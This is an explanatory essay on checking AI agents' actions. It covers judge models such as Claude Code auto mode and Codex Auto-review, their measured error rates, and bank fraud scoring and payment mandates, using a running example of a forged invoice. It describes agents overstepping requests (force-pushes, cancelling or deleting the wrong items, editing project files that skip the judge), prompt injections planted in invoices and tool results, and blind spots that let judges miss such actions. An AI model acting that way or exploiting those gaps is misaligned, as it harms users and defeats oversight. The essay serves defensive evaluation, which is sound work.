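2. Some calls skip the judge. Reading and searching change nothing, so they go ahead. So do edits to files in the project folder, because the user can review them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
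3. All other calls, such as shell commands and requests to outside services, go to the judge's first stage. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to "err on the side of blocking".
4. If the first stage flags a call, the second stage takes the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most calls never get this far, which saves time and money.
5. If the second stage blocks the call, the harness gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to take over. If no user is present, the program stops.

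Auto mode also suspends standing permissions that would let dangerous commands skip the judge, such as permission to run any Python program.

The judge's instructions include more than twenty rules about what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or turning off logging. The judge must also treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user approves it, so a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch of them.

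### What the judge gets to read

The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the judge into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user approved something earlier. It also removes tool results because they can contain prompt injections.

When Anthropic also gave the judge the explanations and results, the judge did worse on overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read. When the judge received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest bad actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

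However, the judge can't determine where a value came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Similarly, for Dana's payment, the judge would receive her sentence and a call to send $1,840 to account 000987654321, but neither the invoice nor the supplier records. It could either block every payment to an account number that Dana hadn't typed or let the changed account through. It has a better chance of catching the second payment if both calls happen in the same session, because both would then be in the transcript. It would catch the wrong toner only if the call named the cartridge and Dana had mentioned her printer.

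The agent still has to read the tool results that are removed from the judge's input, so a separate scanner checks them for planted instructions and adds a warning if it finds any. When the agent hands part of the job to a helper agent, the agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so whatever the agent asks for looks authorized. Auto mode therefore judges the handover and reviews the helper's actions before the results come back.

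The user's message strongly influences these decisions. *Ajar* (2026), which measures how much unneeded permission various defenses leave open, got the agent to propose particular calls by instructing it to make them. When the instruction was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. That is reasonable if the user wrote the instruction, but if another program copies an email into the user's message, instructions in the email have the same authority as the user's own.

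### How often it was wrong

In March 2026 Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic staff, false alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions, misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks, misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but let through roughly two and a half to three times as many bad actions. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because too many interruptions would push users back to running the agent without any checks.

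Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from real mistakes. With only 52 cases, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out any overstepping that nobody noticed, because the cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The judge treated the request as permission for that method. In other cases, the judge treated the user's approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

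### Ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate* and got far worse results. They wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many items they might cover, and whether they concerned a live system. For "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", the agent was allowed to cancel job-dev-4812-a but had to leave job-dev-4812-s alone.

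The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected an item outside the request. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through (81.0%). The judge reviewed 91 of the 142 and allowed 64 (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 legitimate actions it reviewed (31.9%). The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without any permission checks.

Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, and the differences between the tests support this. Anthropic's 52 cases were dangerous actions that came up in ordinary work. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, and canceling one wrong test job doesn't look dangerous. The judge did worst when the request named a single target, missing 94.4% of unauthorized actions, compared with 77.6% for the broadest requests, though the mix of tasks explains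 part of that difference. The judge also never received the tool results, so it couldn't look up whose job it was.

The remaining difference comes from calls that skip the judge. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in the project folder, and when the agent couldn't find the proper command, it often edited those lists. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions, and all 51 unauthorized edits went through. Most real cloud storage doesn't work this way, so the 81.0% probably overstates the risk in ordinary use, and the 70.3% is a fairer measure of the judge. But many companies do keep the settings of live systems in project files, so edits that skip the judge are a real risk for them.

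The results for live systems are also discouraging. The judge's miss rate was lower there than on low-impact systems (74.7% versus 88.1%), but its false-alarm rate was higher (34.8% versus 9.2%). When the stakes were higher, the judge mostly became more cautious rather than better at telling wanted actions from unwanted ones.

### Changes since March

According to the August announcement that made auto mode the default, Anthropic now also gives the judge a code repository's current state before any command that might discard unsaved work. When the agent wants to send code somewhere, the judge is told whether that place is public or private. This is a sensible way around the original restriction, because the software collects these facts itself and doesn't take them from the agent or from a document that an attacker may have written. Anthropic also added actions that the judge is never supposed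 to approve, even if the user asks, such as sending secrets outside the company.

Some of these changes followed a test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes it as a pilot that combined failures inserted into records of real sessions with existing benchmarks and other attacks. After Anthropic had fixed the weaknesses that Apollo reported, Apollo tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved judge caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would normally do by itself, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17% for overeager actions, and Apollo didn't rerun the ambiguous requests. (In the experiment with paid testers,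 auto mode missed 11%.)

### OpenAI's and Google's judges

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. It needs approval only to go outside those limits, and with Auto-review a second agent decides whether to approve, in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After 4 of the 7 denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user.

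Google's Chrome browser has an agent that clicks and types on web pages. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, vetoes actions that don't serve the user's stated goal. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that the critic receives only metadata about each action and none of the page's unfiltered content, so a malicious page can't pass text to it directly. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes the same design. Neither source gives an error rate for the critic.

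The three companies chose different inputs for their judges:

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Chrome's critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Most calls except reading and project edits | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | Each proposed action on the web |
| Receives | User's messages, tool calls, some facts about the repository | User's messages, agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results | Metadata about the action |
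| Doesn't receive | Agent's explanations, tool results | Agent's hidden reasoning | Unfiltered web content |
| After repeated refusals | User takes over | Harness stops the current turn | Agent can return control to the user |

OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice from Anthropic. Its reviewer, described in *Auto-review*, gets the tool results and can look up missing facts, though it rarely does. If Dana's agent had read both the invoice and the supplier records, such a reviewer could notice that the account numbers differ. But it would also read anything a criminal had written on the invoice, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their own testers found ways to mislead it. Chrome mostly avoids this choice for payments because its agent is designed to stop and get the user's permission before a purchase or payment, so Dana would again have to check the screen herself.

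In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% if those users were right. It missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. On prompt injections, it missed 0.7% of attempts to run an attacker's code or send data out. When Trębacz and colleagues included attacks that deleted or altered data, the miss rate rose to 9.8%, though they judged most of the extra misses not very serious. We can't conclude from the 9.7% that OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used cases from real sessions.

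Trajectory Labs, an outside tester that Anthropic commissioned, compared the two in July 2026 by trying 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But auto mode had almost nothing to stop, because the injections succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average even with all permission checks off. The OpenAI results are better evidence of a judge's value, because Auto-review cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

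### Identical actions, different permission

Suppose a bookkeeping agent tells Dana's agent, "Dana has approved the Acme payment." Dana's agent makes the same call whether or not she approved it, so no judge can tell from the call alone whether she did.

*Same Action, Different Justification*, a paper from an ICML 2026 workshop, tested judges on pairs of actions with the same tool, target and inputs, where an authorized request led to only one of the two. A check separates a pair if it allows the justified action and blocks the other. Keyword filters separated none. A language model that received the user's input and the action separated two of the five kinds of pair. One of the kinds it failed on required checking whether a verifiable chain of instructions led back to the user, and there it usually erred by allowing the action. Three stronger models failed in the same way, so the problem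 was probably missing information rather than the models' ability.

The paper's own system, Causal-Chain Authorization, adds trusted records of where an instruction came from, what power each agent passed on, and whether the record of these steps is complete. With these, it separated all five kinds of pair, and a typical decision took 0.1 milliseconds. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the system received exactly the information that distinguished the pairs. *Same Action, Different Justification* also acknowledges that it doesn't solve the problem of false content inside a valid chain. Dana did ask for the Acme invoice to be paid, so a payment to the account on a forged invoice has a valid chain behind it.

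A judge with the right evidence may still not use it well. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on cases that kept the operation fixed and changed only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund might be allowed while an employee's delegated authority is active and forbidden after someone revokes it. Two of the judges were right on all 160 cases. Most of the others allowed some forbidden operations and rejected some permitted ones. One of the eight was a content filter that looks for harmful material, so it would not be expected to flag an unauthorized refund. It allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations.

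Adding a second judge doesn't necessarily help. On another 1,215 requests, Jing and colleagues' best judge made one wrong approval. Requiring a second judge to agree caught that error but also blocked 171 legitimate requests. They also found that some judges seemed strict only because their answers were unreadable. When they asked one small model for a structured explanation, it gave no usable decision in 117 to 124 of 160 cases. The software blocked the operation each time, so these failures would count as successes if the judge were measured by the number of bad actions it stops.

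### Identical commands, different effects

A judge may also need to know what an action will do. Someone who asks a coding agent to rebuild a program expects it to run `make clean && make`, but a separate file of instructions in the project determines which files this deletes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 102 dangerous tasks, in which a tool secretly damages files, with a task that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

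The Caper system runs each command in a sandbox with no network connection and holds back the output. It then gives the judge a short report of which files changed and what the command tried to contact. If the judge approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

| What the judge received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
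|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Also a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Also the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects made the judge safer but no better at recognizing harmless commands. It could distinguish dangerous commands from their harmless twins only when it was given the observed effects. Auto mode allowed harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 3.9% of the harmless twins. Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the judge, so these figures aren't for the version Anthropic ships.

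Dana's agent can't try out a bank transfer in a sandbox, because the sandbox can't reverse the transfer. The closest substitute is for the bank to describe the payment before making it, as in the OAuth draft by Rosomakho and colleagues.

To catch her three errors, a judge would need Acme's account number from the supplier records, the earlier payments for this invoice, and both the last toner order and the new product page. With that information, ordinary software can compare the account numbers and count the payments more reliably than a model can. The judge is most useful for the toner, because that check requires reading a product description and deciding whether the toner fits.

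### Letting the model label and the rules decide

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly. A model fills in five labels for each proposed call, and a fixed list of rules turns the labels into a decision.

In their example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. While looking up the transaction, the agent finds a note from an attacker, Eve, that tells it to send the money to her. The labels for the two possible payments are:

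| Question | Payment to Eve | Payment to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user want an action, or only a conversation? | Action | Action |
| Is the goal clear? | Clear | Clear |
| How risky is the action? | High | High |
| Does this tool serve the goal? | Directly | Directly |
| Does the request justify the inputs? | No | Yes |

The policy engine goes through its rules in order and applies the first one that matches. One rule denies any call whose inputs the request doesn't justify, so the payment to Eve fails. The agent receives the reason and can then pay Bob. If the labels match no rule, or the model's output is invalid, the engine denies the call.

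The model can't output "allow" directly. To get a bad payment through, an attacker has to get the model to produce a set of labels that satisfies a rule for allowing it. The first two labels depend only on the user's request, so text in a document can't change them. Sapien similarly asks its models only narrow yes/no questions. The rules also leave a record, so a person can see which label led to a wrong decision.

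Ma and colleagues ran 7,545 prompt injection attempts on each of two large models with the defense in place, and no malicious call went through. Without the defense, 26.49% of the attempts on one of these models had succeeded. On a much smaller model, 1.50% succeeded even with the defense. In a harder test, they gave the labeling model 95 malicious calls directly, along with text that included the rules and instructions on which labels to choose. The text often lowered the risk label, but the engine still denied all 95 calls.

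This protection made the agent less useful. With the more vulnerable of the two large models, the share of tasks completed during the attacks fell from 62.37% to 50.13%. Nearly all of that loss came from open-ended tasks, where the agent may have to follow useful instructions from someone other than the user. On shopping tasks, completion fell from 45.11% to 9.33%.

The fixed rules also make decisions only slightly more consistent. Ma and colleagues ran 50 queries 20 times each. MetaPermit gave the same verdict every time for 21 queries (42%), compared with 16 (32%) for a model that decided directly. For the other 29 queries, MetaPermit sometimes allowed and sometimes denied the same call. Its verdicts vary because the rules are applied to labels from the model, which doesn't always label the same call the same way.

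Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can't check whether a label is correct. Alice's request gave the model enough information to rule out Eve. But Dana's request names Acme without giving an account, so the model might well judge the account number on a forged invoice to be justified. The five labels also don't cover whether someone has already paid the invoice. A developer could add a label for this, but it would be safer to have the software look up earlier payments and pass the result directly to the rules.

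## Scoring unusual actions as banks score payments

A judge model compares an action with the user's request. Dana's bank doesn't receive her request, so it can only compare her $1,840 payment with her earlier payments and with known frauds. The same approach could flag unusual actions by an agent. However, it may flag a payment the customer wants and miss a bad one that looks ordinary.

### How a bank scores a payment

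Scoring usually happens while the customer waits:

1. The payment message arrives. For a bank transfer, it contains the amount, the receiving account and the payee's name, and the bank's app adds details about the device.
2. Software computes features, which are facts in a form that a model can use. Examples are the amount divided by the customer's usual amount, whether the receiving account is new, whether the phone is familiar, and the number of payments in the last hour.
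3. A model trained on past payments turns the features into a score, ideally the probability of fraud.
4. The bank approves the payment if the score is low and declines it if the score is high. In between, it challenges the customer, for example by asking for a code or a fingerprint.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which also contains the dynamic linking rule, requires payment providers to consider at least these features: the amount, stolen credentials, known types of fraud, signs of malware and, if they supplied the customer's device or software, any abnormal use of it.

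Suppose 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. In a simple model, each feature multiplies the odds of fraud. If a new receiving account multiplies them by 10 and a familiar phone halves them, Dana's payment to the changed account has odds of about 5 in 1,000, or a score of 0.5%. If the bank challenges only payments that score above 1%, this one goes through. Real models also learn from combinations of features, such as a new account together with an unusually large amount, but that combination won't flag Dana's payment if Acme's invoices are usually about this size.

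### Late and missing labels

The bank trains the model on past payments labeled as fraudulent or genuine. Most labels come from customers. When someone disputes a charge, the bank investigates and records the payment as fraud. A payment that nobody disputes counts as genuine.

These labels arrive late. Suppose last month's payments included 100 frauds, but customers have reported only 60 so far. If the bank trains its model on those payments now, the model learns from the other 40 as genuine payments. If the bank waits six months for more reports, the labels improve, but criminals may have changed their methods by then. Even six months is too short for some frauds. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banks' trade association, notes that victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realize what happened.

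Other labels never arrive. Customers may overlook small frauds, and when the bank declines a payment, it often doesn't learn whether the payment was fraudulent. A model that wrongly declines one kind of payment may therefore keep doing so. A bank can let a few mildly suspicious payments through at random to find out, but it has to accept some losses.

Labels will be even scarcer for agents, because many unwanted actions don't lead to a dispute. Dana would report money lost to a criminal, though perhaps only weeks later, when Acme asked why she hadn't paid. If the agent ordered the wrong cartridge, she might just put it in a drawer and not report it. Her approvals would also be poor labels, since the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped few of the dangerous commands.

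Better labels come from a person who compares a random sample of the agent's actions, including those the check blocked, with the user's requests. But if only 0.1% of actions are unwanted, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one unwanted action. The reviewer should examine a larger share of the high-scoring actions and correct for this when estimating the overall rate of unwanted actions.

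### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agent service handles 1,000,000 actions, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are unwanted. Suppose also that its check has the error rates Anthropic published for auto mode, a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate. The check catches 830 of the unwanted actions and misses 170. It also stops 0.4% of the 999,000 wanted actions, which is 3,996. Only 830 of its 4,826 alarms are right, or about 17%. (It is a coincidence that this matches the miss rate.)

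In general, if $\pi$ is the share of actions that are unwanted, $m$ is the miss rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}.$$

With the same check, the result depends heavily on $\pi$:

| Unwanted actions per million | Caught | Wanted actions stopped | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |
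| 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |

A developer who tests the check on a set where half the actions are unwanted would find that more than 99% of its alarms are right, but that figure is almost useless for predicting how the check will perform in use.

Banks deal with similarly rare events. According to UK Finance, fraud on British cards was 0.057% of spending in 2025. Banks stopped a little over twice that amount, so attempted fraud totalled roughly 0.18% of spending.

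Catching more of the unwanted actions would barely increase the share of alarms that are correct. Even if none were missed, only 20% of alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 0.4% to about 0.08%.

That may not be necessary if an alarm only leads to a question. For a user whose agent takes 20 actions a day, 4,826 alarms per million actions means one question about every ten days, and roughly one in six would concern an action the user didn't want. Many people would accept that, but they would be much less happy if each alarm froze the agent's access to their bank account.

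A second check on the flagged actions can also help. If it misses 20% of unwanted actions and flags 5% of wanted ones, it would stop 664 of the 830 unwanted actions and about 200 of the 3,996 wanted ones, so 77% of the remaining alarms would be right. But the two checks together would miss 336 unwanted actions, up from 170 with the first check alone. This calculation assumes that the second check doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first, which is optimistic if both are language models reading the same transcript.

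### When the real customer approves the payment

In an authorized push payment (APP) scam, a criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. Asking the customer to verify their identity does little to stop the scam, because the real customer is making the payment and can pass the check.

Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) gives UK Finance's latest figures. Victims lost £316 million to APP scams in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, in 138,345 cases. Unauthorized fraud, in which someone else makes the payment, cost £343.5 million, down 2%. The account holders themselves therefore sent nearly half of the money lost. (Banks returned 65% of APP losses to the victims. Who should bear such losses is a matter for a later section.)

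UK Finance divides these scams into two groups. In malicious redirection, the customer means to pay a genuine payee, but a criminal diverts the money. In malicious payee fraud, the customer pays the intended recipient, who turns out to be dishonest.

Dana's changed account number is a case of redirection, which UK Finance calls an invoice and mandate scam. Such scams cost £41.3 million in 2025. Businesses lost £28 million of that, or about £23,000 per case. According to UK Finance, businesses regularly make large genuine payments, so a false one is harder to spot.

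#### Payee-name checks

A payee-name check, called Confirmation of Payee in the UK, compares the name the payer entered with the name on the receiving account. If Dana's agent enters "Acme" but the account belongs to someone else, the bank reports a mismatch.

UK Finance says that name checks and warnings may help catch redirection scams, whose share of APP losses fell from over half in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. Losses to invoice and mandate scams fell from £68.8 million to £41.3 million. These declines are weak evidence for name checks in particular, because banks introduced other measures over the same period and criminals may have switched methods. Losses to purchase scams, in which the buyer pays for goods that never arrive, rose from £51.1 million to £118.1 million.

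A name check can't detect a dishonest payee who uses the right name. Malicious payee fraud of all kinds cost £437 million in 2025, 35% more than the year before.

With an agent, the result also depends on where the name comes from. If the agent copies the name and account number from a forged invoice, the criminal can choose a name that matches the account, so the harness should take the name from Dana's supplier records. It should also stop the payment if the names don't match, because a model might accept "Acme Receivables" as close enough.

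Comparing the account with the supplier records works better still. Suppose that of 1,000 invoices, 5 show a criminal's account, 20 show an existing supplier's genuine new account, and 100 come from new suppliers. If the bank's records show only that Dana has never paid an account before, the chance of fraud is 5 in 125, or 4%. If the harness finds that an existing supplier's account has changed, the chance is 5 in 25, or 20%. These numbers are invented, but checking the supplier records will always give a stronger warning because it leaves out the new suppliers.

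#### Warnings and delays

UK Finance thinks public campaigns and warnings during payment probably reduced scams in which criminals pose as the police or the victim's bank. Losses to these scams fell 18% in 2025. It is more pessimistic about investment scams, because people who trust the payee are likely to pay despite warnings. These scams also often start with small payments, so that later, larger ones look less unusual. In romance scams, the average victim makes 9.7 payments, and each one that passes makes the next more likely to be scored as normal.

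An agent's harness can stop at every warning, while a person may ignore some out of boredom or under pressure from a caller. But stopping only passes the decision to Dana, who still has to find out whether the account is Acme's.

The best evidence in UK Finance's report on delaying payments comes from bank branches. Under the Banking Protocol, staff call the police while the customer is still there if they suspect a scam. In April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 returned to a branch because the company wanted another £15,000. A staff member called the police, who arrested two people waiting outside in a van. UK Finance reports that the scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and saved £58.8 million, or about £4,900 per call. The scheme combines a delay with questions from somebody outside the situation, so these figures don't show what a delay alone would achieve.

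### Which signals still work for an agent

Many of the bank's features work for an agent, but some of the ones that identify a person don't:

| Signal | With an agent |
|---|---|
| Amount compared with past payments | Still useful |
| New payee or changed account | Still useful |
| Many customers suddenly paying one account | Still useful |
| Number of payments per hour | Needs new limits, since an agent may pay 20 bills in a minute |
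| Typing, swiping and hesitation | Absent, or obviously automated |
| Device and location | May identify only the server running the agent |
| Usual hours | Mostly lost, since an agent can work at 3 a.m. |
| The user's stated task | New |
| The log of tool calls and where each value came from | New |

Losing the human signals matters because banks use them to catch thieves who have the right password. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection, write in a foreword to UK Finance's report that behavioral data can reveal subtle anomalies "even with valid credentials". If an agent operates the bank's website, its clicks may resemble an automated attack. The bank could exempt known agents from behavioral checks, but then a thief who steals an agent's credentials would be exempt too. A better solution is for agents to identify themselves with cryptographic keys, as later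 sections describe.

The nearest established case is open banking, in which a customer lets another company's app start payments from their bank account. According to Open Banking (2026), the organization behind the UK system, banks report that fraud there is growing broadly in line with the number of payments. Criminals still succeed mainly by deceiving people, including through newer scams involving payment links and fake refunds.

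#### Detecting anomalies in the agent's log

The new signals are mostly in the harness, which has the request and every tool call. An anomaly detector could use them to learn which steps normally follow one another in a given kind of task. One way to measure how unusual a step is, in bits, is

$$S = -\log_2 P(\text{step} \mid \text{task and earlier steps}).$$

Suppose that when Dana's agent pays invoices, 90% of the time it sends the money right after looking up the supplier. A payment at that point scores 0.15 bits. If the agent pays right after reading the invoice only 2% of the time, a payment without the lookup scores 5.6 bits, and the harness could hold it for review.

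The score should take the agent's task into account. An export of all customer records may be routine for an agent that makes nightly backups, but it should score as highly unusual when the user asked for a summary.

The detector needs a history, though, and people often use agents for jobs they have never done. If Dana asks her agent to book a hotel for the first time, nearly every step will be unusual. The developer can compare her booking with other users' hotel bookings, but this requires collecting their logs, which may contain private messages and account details.

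A detector also learns to treat an agent's frequent misbehavior as normal. In one of Lim and Neo's setups, an agent overstepped its instructions in 94% of sessions. A detector trained on those sessions might flag the 6% in which the agent behaved properly. Anomaly detection is therefore better suited to finding a hijacked agent or a sudden change than an agent that is routinely overeager.

In Dana's case, scoring has a good chance of catching the changed account if the detector compares it with Acme's old one. It may catch the second payment, since two transfers of $1,840 to the same supplier on one day are unusual, but a retry a month later would look like the next invoice. It would almost certainly miss the wrong toner, because a $139 order from her usual shop looks normal.

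### Earning higher limits

Scores can also determine when a payment may skip an extra check. European law normally requires strong customer authentication for online payments, meaning two kinds of proof from among something the customer knows, has, or is. A provider may skip it for a low-risk payment if the provider's measured fraud rate is low enough. The regulation sets these limits:

| Largest payment | Maximum fraud rate, online card payments | Maximum fraud rate, online transfers |
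|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The provider calculates its fraud rate by dividing the value of fraudulent payments by the value of all payments of the same type over the last 90 days. Fraudulent payments count even if the provider later recovers the money. A provider with €8,000 of fraud in €10 million of online card payments has a rate of 0.08% and can skip authentication only for payments up to €100. To raise that limit to €250, it would have to cut fraud to €6,000 on the same volume of payments.

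The fraud rate covers payments of every size, as the European Banking Authority (EBA) confirmed in *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)*. A provider therefore can't qualify for the €500 limit by counting only its payments between €250 and €500. The EBA also says each provider qualifies on its own rate, whatever the rates of the other providers involved in the payment.

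To use the exemption, a provider must have a low rate, score each payment in real time, and find none of the listed warning signs, such as abnormal spending or an abnormal location. Auditors review the model and the reported rates every year. Under *Exemptions from strong customer authentication*, the UK's copy of these rules, a provider whose rate stays above a limit for two consecutive quarters loses the exemption for that limit. It can use the exemption again after one quarter at or below the limit.

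The Acme invoice is too large for this exemption at any fraud rate. A separate exemption could apply if Dana had added Acme to her bank's list of trusted payees. Adding a payee requires strong authentication, but later payments to that payee may skip it. This arrangement suits an agent well, provided the agent can't change the list or complete the authentication itself.

The current limits will probably last for some time. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to 0. Parliament still had to approve it. According to *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so late 2028 at the earliest. The regulation will strengthen monitoring of instant transfers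 and make refunds depend partly on whether the provider monitored the payment properly.

#### Could an agent qualify in the same way?

An agent could start with a low limit for payments without confirmation and earn a higher one by making few unwanted payments. The main difficulty is collecting enough evidence. If the true rate of unwanted payments is $q$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent payments is about $e^{-qn}$. For this chance to be below 5%, $n$ must be about $3/q$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.13%, the agent would need about 2,300 payments without an error. For 0.01%, it would need 30,000. (The European rule measures value rather than the number of payments, so a few large errors can matter more than many small ones.)

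If Dana's agent makes 20 payments a month, 30,000 payments would take 125 years, so the company that makes the agent would have to pool results from many users. The company should keep different kinds of action separate, as the European rule does with cards and transfers, because an agent can be good at buying groceries but bad at paying invoices.

Someone also has to count the unwanted payments honestly. A bank's fraud rate is based mostly on reported fraud, but an agent's rate should also include the wrong toner and the second payment to Acme, which customers may never report as fraud. The agent's maker benefits financially from a low rate, so banks' yearly audits are worth copying.

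Agents' limits need to drop sooner than under the European rule. An agent company may replace its model overnight, and the new version may behave differently from the one whose record justified the limit. Each new version should have a lower limit until it has its own record. Waiting for two bad quarters before lowering the limit would also be too slow for an agent that makes thousands of payments a day. The company could lower it as soon as confirmed errors exceed a set number, without waiting for late reports.

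Even an excellent record can't rule out a sudden large loss. The $3/q$ calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a new prompt injection could work on every copy of an agent on the same afternoon. If 10,000 users had each let their agent spend €500 without asking, criminals could take up to €5 million. An agent company that offers higher limits should therefore also limit the total that all its agents can send to any one new account.

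## What bank mandates teach about standing permission

An agent would need thousands of good payments to earn a higher limit, but an electricity company can start taking money from a new customer's bank account within weeks. The customer gives the company a mandate, a recorded permission to take payments within stated conditions, and doesn't have to approve each bill. Banks can allow this because they check payments against the mandate before the money moves, let customers reclaim it afterwards, or combine the two.

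### Direct debits

In a direct debit, the biller collects the money from the payer's account. SEPA, the Single Euro Payments Area, has a general direct debit scheme called Core and another for business payers only.

Under Core, the customer signs a mandate and gives it to the biller. *SEPA Direct Debits* (Max-EuP 2012) calls a design "indirect authorization" when the document the biller receives includes the customer's permission to the bank. The bank normally has no separate record to compare a payment with, so the customer relies on notice and refunds. The biller announces each collection two weeks ahead, or with less notice if the customer has agreed (Worldpay, *SEPA eMandate and best practice*). The customer can get any collection refunded within eight weeks without giving a reason, and an unauthorized one within 13 months (European Payments Council, *SEPA Direct Debit (SDD)*). The biller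 bears the cost of returned payments (PXP, *Payment Methods & Rails*).

The European Payments Council's *SEPA Direct Debit B2B Scheme Rulebook 2025 version 1.0* (2024) attributes the business scheme's stricter checks to the large amounts involved and the lack of refunds for authorized payments. The payer's bank must confirm the mandate's details with the payer before the first collection. It then stores them and compares every later collection with them. If the details don't match, the bank follows the payer's instructions. The payer can also refuse a collection before settlement without giving a reason, and the bank may reject obvious errors such as duplicates. However, the banks are "not concerned with or bound by" the contract between the two companies, so a biller with a valid mandate can still collect money it isn't owed.

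British direct debits work more like Core. Under the guarantee on the official Direct Debit website, the biller normally gives 10 working days' notice of any change in the amount or date. If the biller or the bank makes an error, the customer's bank must refund the full amount immediately. Bacs, which runs the scheme, applies this even to a mandate with a forged signature. The bank refunds the customer first and then reclaims the money from the biller. This is sensible because the biller accepted the mandate and had the best chance to notice the forgery.

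### Card payments started by the merchant

When someone saves a card with a streaming service, the service can charge it every month without the customer being present. The customer normally authenticates once, at the start, and the service links later charges to that first payment.

The agreed price stays between the customer and the merchant. In a comparison of payment methods, Yapily's *What are commercial VRPs* lists the limits on a saved card as "agreed with the business". The card issuer can score a charge for fraud, but it usually can't tell whether the subscription should cost $12 or $21. Customers have to notice the error themselves and dispute the charge, which may lead the issuer to reverse it in a chargeback. (The EU's coming payment regulation will state more clearly when merchant-started payments need strong authentication, according to Arthur Cox.)

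### Variable recurring payments in the UK

The mandate for a variable recurring payment (VRP) contains the payment limits. Under the standard in Open Banking Limited's *Variable Recurring Payments* (2026), the customer fixes the payee's account, a maximum per payment, a maximum per period and an expiry date, which can be left open. The customer's bank shows these terms and authenticates the customer once. After that, it must reject any payment outside the limits. The customer gets a notice after each payment, but notice beforehand is optional.

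If a mandate starts partway through a calendar month, its monthly limit shrinks in proportion for that month. With a £200 limit and a start date of June 16, the payee can collect only £100 in June.

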